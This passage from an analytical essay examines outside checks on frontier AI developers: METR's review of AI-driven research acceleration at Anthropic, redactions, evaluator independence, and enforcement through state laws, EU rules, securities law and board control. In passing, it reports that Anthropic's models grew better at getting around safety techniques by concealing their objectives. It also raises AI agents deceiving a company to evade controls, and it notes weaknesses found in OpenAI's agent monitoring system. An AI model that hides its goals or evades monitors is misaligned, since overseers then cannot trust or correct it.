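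Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR called its access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it examined the company without testing its models.

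METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

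METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal emoji polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. People may feel far more productive while still waiting days for a training run to finish.

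### What Anthropic removed

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. At the start of the report, METR said it had been free to share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. The redacted evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

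Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

This reason is believable. If a company published which methods speed up AI research, its competitors could use them too, and anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want that. But the same right to redact would let a company hide evidence that was merely embarrassing. Readers have only METR's word for what was redacted, and METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

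The redactions did not remove the main finding, but this is weaker evidence of candour than some people would think. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before.

It is more troubling that Anthropic, midway through the work, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. There may be an innocent explanation, since much research serves both purposes and is hard to classify. But outsiders badly need this figure and cannot work it out from Anthropic's prospectus, and METR was unusually well placed to check it.

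### The wording of the August report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's account of automated research in the August Risk Report and found that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

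Anthropic can fairly reply that its public sentence matched its best estimate. Nobody could have shown from public documents that the sentence was misleading, because it misled by leaving out Anthropic's doubt. The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy set its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress, so the public needed to know that the company might already have passed it.

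METR's findings did not make it obvious whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) divides the threshold into two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Cotra did not work on the assessment, but concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A stricter reader could disagree, because if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, short of doubling it.

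Anthropic changed its position quickly. In August it wrote that it had "not yet" met the threshold. In early November, as Zinner reports, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" it, and on 10 November it told them that it had.

METR's work may have sped up the change, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Anthropic had three more months of data by then, and the legal risks of misleading investors gave it another reason to be careful.

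### What the episode says about Anthropic

Anthropic let METR read the private report alongside the public one, which a company with a great deal to hide would have been reluctant to do. It also let METR publish its unflattering comparison of the two. Both decisions are fairly good evidence that Anthropic will accept criticism from reviewers it has invited. The August wording is evidence that, without such reviewers, Anthropic may describe an uncomfortable result in the mildest terms that are still accurate.

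Inviting evaluators will probably become less informative as more companies do it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable for decisions based on information it cannot publish. It was giving METR "employee-like access" and working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use independent evaluators, and OpenAI named four evaluators of its own a month later. Once every large developer has evaluators working inside it, the terms of their work will be more informative than their presence.

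### Whether METR is independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

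METR's record is some evidence of its independence. It has said publicly that one Anthropic report did not support its conclusion and that another understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A reviewer swayed by friendships at the company would be unlikely to do that. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

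Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. METR depends on Anthropic for access, much as the Gujarat auditors depended on the plants for fees. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that can do this work only while the company grants it access arguably depends on the company operationally, even if both sides are honest.

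### Questions to ask about any outside review

The answers in the last column are for METR's November assessment.

| Question | Why it matters | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | A reviewer who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be gentle | Anthropic |
| Who paid? | Fees create the same pressure | Nobody paid METR, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models |
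| What did the reviewer see? | A conclusion cannot be better than the evidence behind it | Internal data and staff; Anthropic could refuse individual requests |
| Who could narrow the scope? | A company can avoid a bad answer by withdrawing the question | Anthropic, which dropped the check on computing power |
| Who could edit the report? | Readers may not see what the reviewer relied on | METR controlled its conclusions, and Anthropic could remove non-public information |
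| Could the reviewer publish bad news? | Otherwise silence and approval look the same | Yes, and it did |

Outsiders should also ask whether anyone has checked a company's claim to have fixed the problems an audit found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting the system in use, but that METR had not verified this. Reviewers also need staff to feel safe answering their questions, so OpenAI's dismissal of its technical contact for METR matters to people outside the company.

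AI auditing could copy some of the Gujarat terms more easily than others. Assigning auditors at random would not achieve much while only a handful of organisations have the necessary skills, though a public body could at least choose among them. A common pool would be simpler, because every frontier developer could pay into a fund according to its size, and the fund could pay the auditors regardless of their findings.

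The repeat measurements would be the most valuable part to copy, and they would also help with redactions. A second team, picked by neither the company nor the first auditor, could see the full evidence and report publicly whether it supports the conclusion and whether each redaction protects a real secret. The evidence would stay confidential, but readers would no longer have to rely on one reviewer's word.

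## Checking who can enforce a commitment

An auditor can report that a company broke a promise, but somebody else has to penalize the company. If nobody can, the promise is close to cheap talk. Enforcement makes it a tied-hands signal, which carries a penalty only if the sender breaks its word.

The strength of a commitment as a signal depends on the penalty for breaking it and the chance that someone proves the breach. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by breaking its safety framework to release a model early, and there is a 20% chance that someone would prove it. A careless developer would break the promise if the fine were $1 million, an expected cost of $200,000, but not if it were $400 million, an expected cost of $80 million. A large fine would also make a careless developer hesitate to make the promise at all, while a developer that means to keep its promise loses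 almost nothing whatever the fine.

For any commitment, an outsider can ask who could act on a breach, what evidence they could get, and what penalty they could impose.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks by law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat much of it word for word. The main duties apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

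| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Section protecting whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
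| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Each law requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The developer must also comply with what it publishes, so a state can enforce promises the developer made voluntarily. But the laws do not set the thresholds or the safeguards, so a company can comply by publishing a framework that requires little of it. It can also change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new text with a justification.

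All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exception doesn't cover breaking the company's own framework, so a company that honestly misread its framework could still face a fine. An attorney general would first have to prove what the framework meant, which might be hard if the wording is as unclear as it was in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The Midas Project could publicise its accusation, but only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

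### What the attorneys general would know

State officials will see some information that the public will not. Large developers must send them regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, as well as reports of critical safety incidents. The public gets only anonymised yearly totals of these incidents. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should help pay for staff to read the reports.

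SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

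Employees may be a better source of evidence. California and Illinois forbid developers from silencing or punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and share those reports with directors every quarter. In California, if an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

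The list of people whom staff may tell does not include outside evaluators, so these sections would probably not protect messages like those Tomek Korbak sent to METR before OpenAI fired him, though other laws might. California's amendments also removed the protection for contractors.

Illinois will also get evidence from annual audits, starting in 2028. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

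But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The audit also checks whether the developer follows the framework, not whether the framework is any good. California considered a similar requirement. The committee's *SB 53* analysis from July 2025 describes a version of the bill that required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers later dropped the audits.

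### Fines compared with revenue

A $1 million fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 as $13.07 billion, or about $1 million every 40 minutes. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. New York's limits were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and the state cut both by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $30 million fine would still have been about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

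A lawsuit would hurt a company more than the fine alone. An attorney general could obtain internal emails, and customers might leave if a court found that the company had lied about safety. Several violations could also bring several fines. These laws probably work mainly through embarrassment, so they depend heavily on attorneys general being willing to sue. Congress could also override SB 53, because federal law prevails wherever the two conflict.

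### The European Union's code of practice

The EU has much stronger powers. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

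Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models must write a framework, send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Theft of model weights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, unlike under the three American laws.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so it is one of the few outside bodies that could force a costly safety decision.

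It is much less certain that the Commission would use this power on a popular model, because withdrawing one would anger European businesses that rely on it, and probably the US government too. The reports also go mainly to the AI Office, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has satisfied the Commission or has not been examined closely.

### When a government punishes a commitment

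Governments can also penalise a company for keeping a promise. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

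The designation could cost Anthropic far more than any fine under the state laws. Keeping this commitment created the legal risk, so Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of responsibility than a promise that the law already rewards.

### Deceiving customers

General laws against deception also apply to safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that misleads consumers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order, and breaking that order can lead to a very large penalty. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating the order.

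Regulators have already punished false claims about AI, mostly claims by small companies about what their products could do. The FTC required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without showing that it was as good as a human one. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. These cases show that regulators will act on a specific false claim. They are weaker evidence that regulators would act on a statement such as "safety is our highest priority", which courts tend to dismiss as too vague to mislead anyone.

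### Deceiving investors

Investors may have the strongest financial reason to sue. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If investors bought $50 billion of shares and the discovery of a false safety claim pushed the price 2% below what they had paid, they could claim $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

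After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record. Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. The settlement shows that safety claims can lead to costly lawsuits after a disaster, though it does not prove that Massey's claims were false.

However, investors can recover only their own losses. If a company hides a danger to the public but its share price never falls as a result, investors have nothing to claim. They may even profit from the danger, for example if the company's research advances faster than its safeguards improve.

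### What Anthropic's prospectus promises

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic completed its share sale in November at $83 a share. The October document was a draft that the company could still change, and investors' claims depend on the version in effect at the time of the sale. An outsider should therefore compare the two versions, because the company's lawyers may not have wanted to defend a safety statement that appears only in the draft.

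The October cover pages describe a legal duty but contain no specific safety promise. Anthropic told investors that it must balance their financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company could claim to have struck this balance whether it delayed a model or released it.

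The warnings are far more specific. Nolan counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also warned that because models do a growing share of its safety research, misaligned models could undermine that research.

A warning like this protects the company, even though it sounds like an admission against its interest, because an investor who loses money after a disaster will find it harder to claim that Anthropic hid the danger. The warnings are therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic understands the risks, but weak evidence that it manages them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.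 That is fair, but a prospectus exists to inform investors, so it cannot replace a safety report.

Statements about the present are more useful than warnings about the future. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as only possible after it had happened, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate. The same rule may help explain why Anthropic quickly updated investors on whether it had met its threshold for automated research.

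### Protection for forward-looking statements

A 1995 US law protects many statements by listed companies about their plans and forecasts, if the companies label the statements as forward-looking and include meaningful warnings. The law does not protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its prospectus. Courts have a similar doctrine that might still protect a plan accompanied by specific warnings.

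Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it can use the 1995 protection. A plan to double its safety staff would therefore carry less legal risk in a 2027 earnings report than it would have in the prospectus. Other things being equal, outsiders should give more weight to promises a company made when it first sold shares to the public.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's executives

None of the three state laws lets an attorney general block a release just because it is dangerous. A company's board can, so it matters who controls the board and what could make the directors act.

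Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic acknowledges in its description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust that this status does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, and courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. The status mainly protects a board that chooses safety over profit and does little to compel that choice.

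The Trust can do more, because it elects and removes a majority of the directors. It cannot order a delay itself, but it could replace directors who refused one. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in October 2026. The Trust's directors then held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

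Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though not on the Trust's directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust could back the founders against investors who wanted a faster release, but it would struggle to impose a delay that the founders and staff opposed. Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust when loops described the structure, which made the Trust's powers harder to judge.

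This arrangement protects Anthropic's commitments as long as the founders believe in them. Public investors cannot vote the founders out for holding back a profitable model, which removes a common reason for breaking a commitment, but they also cannot force the founders to keep their commitments.

### The OpenAI Foundation's power to stop a release

OpenAI's structure gives a safety body more direct power. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the business's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. When the business's directors decide safety questions, they must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' profits.

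On paper, this is the clearest internal power at either company to compel a costly safety decision. In practice, it depends on a Foundation most of whose directors also oversee the business, though Zico Kolter, the committee's first chair under these terms, does not. The best evidence that the power works would be a dated example of the committee stopping a release that the executives wanted.

The two attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity and could act if OpenAI ignored the terms, but they could also agree to loosen them. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because the structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price. Anthropic's Trust had a similar weakness before the share sale, because a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could have ended it.

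### Whether legal exposure makes promises vaguer

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A promise such as "We will not release a model that scores above 50% on this test" is easy to break. Even if a careful company's safety staff intend to keep that promise, its lawyers may recommend "We will take appropriate measures" instead, because that wording is almost impossible to break.

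There is good evidence from finance that legal risk affects how much companies say publicly. In a 2001 paper, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson reported that technology and drug companies published more forecasts after a 1995 US law reduced the legal risk of making them, especially companies that had been most at risk of lawsuits. Greater liability probably has the opposite effect.

The evidence from AI is much weaker. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how Anthropic replaced precise thresholds with more qualitative ones in October 2024, after which the ratings group SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. California didn't pass SB 53 until almost a year later, so the law cannot have caused Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also loosened their frameworks before the law existed.

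Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 fits the theory better, because it came less than eight weeks after SB 53 made breaking a framework punishable. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change and had publicly supported the law. A $1 million fine would have mattered little to a company that raised $30 billion that month. Competition probably explains the change better than liability does.

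Comparing large and small developers would be a fairer test. SB 53 does not require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to follow a framework. If large developers' frameworks became vaguer after January 2026 and smaller developers' did not, the law would be a likely cause. Legislators could limit vagueness by setting minimum contents for frameworks. New York takes a small step toward this by requiring companies to describe their frameworks "in detail", which California does not.

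Even without a stricter law, a company that wants outsiders to believe a precise promise could write it into its contracts and let large customers cancel without penalty if the company broke it. A company that expected to keep the promise would give up very little by offering this term, but a careless one would risk much of its revenue.
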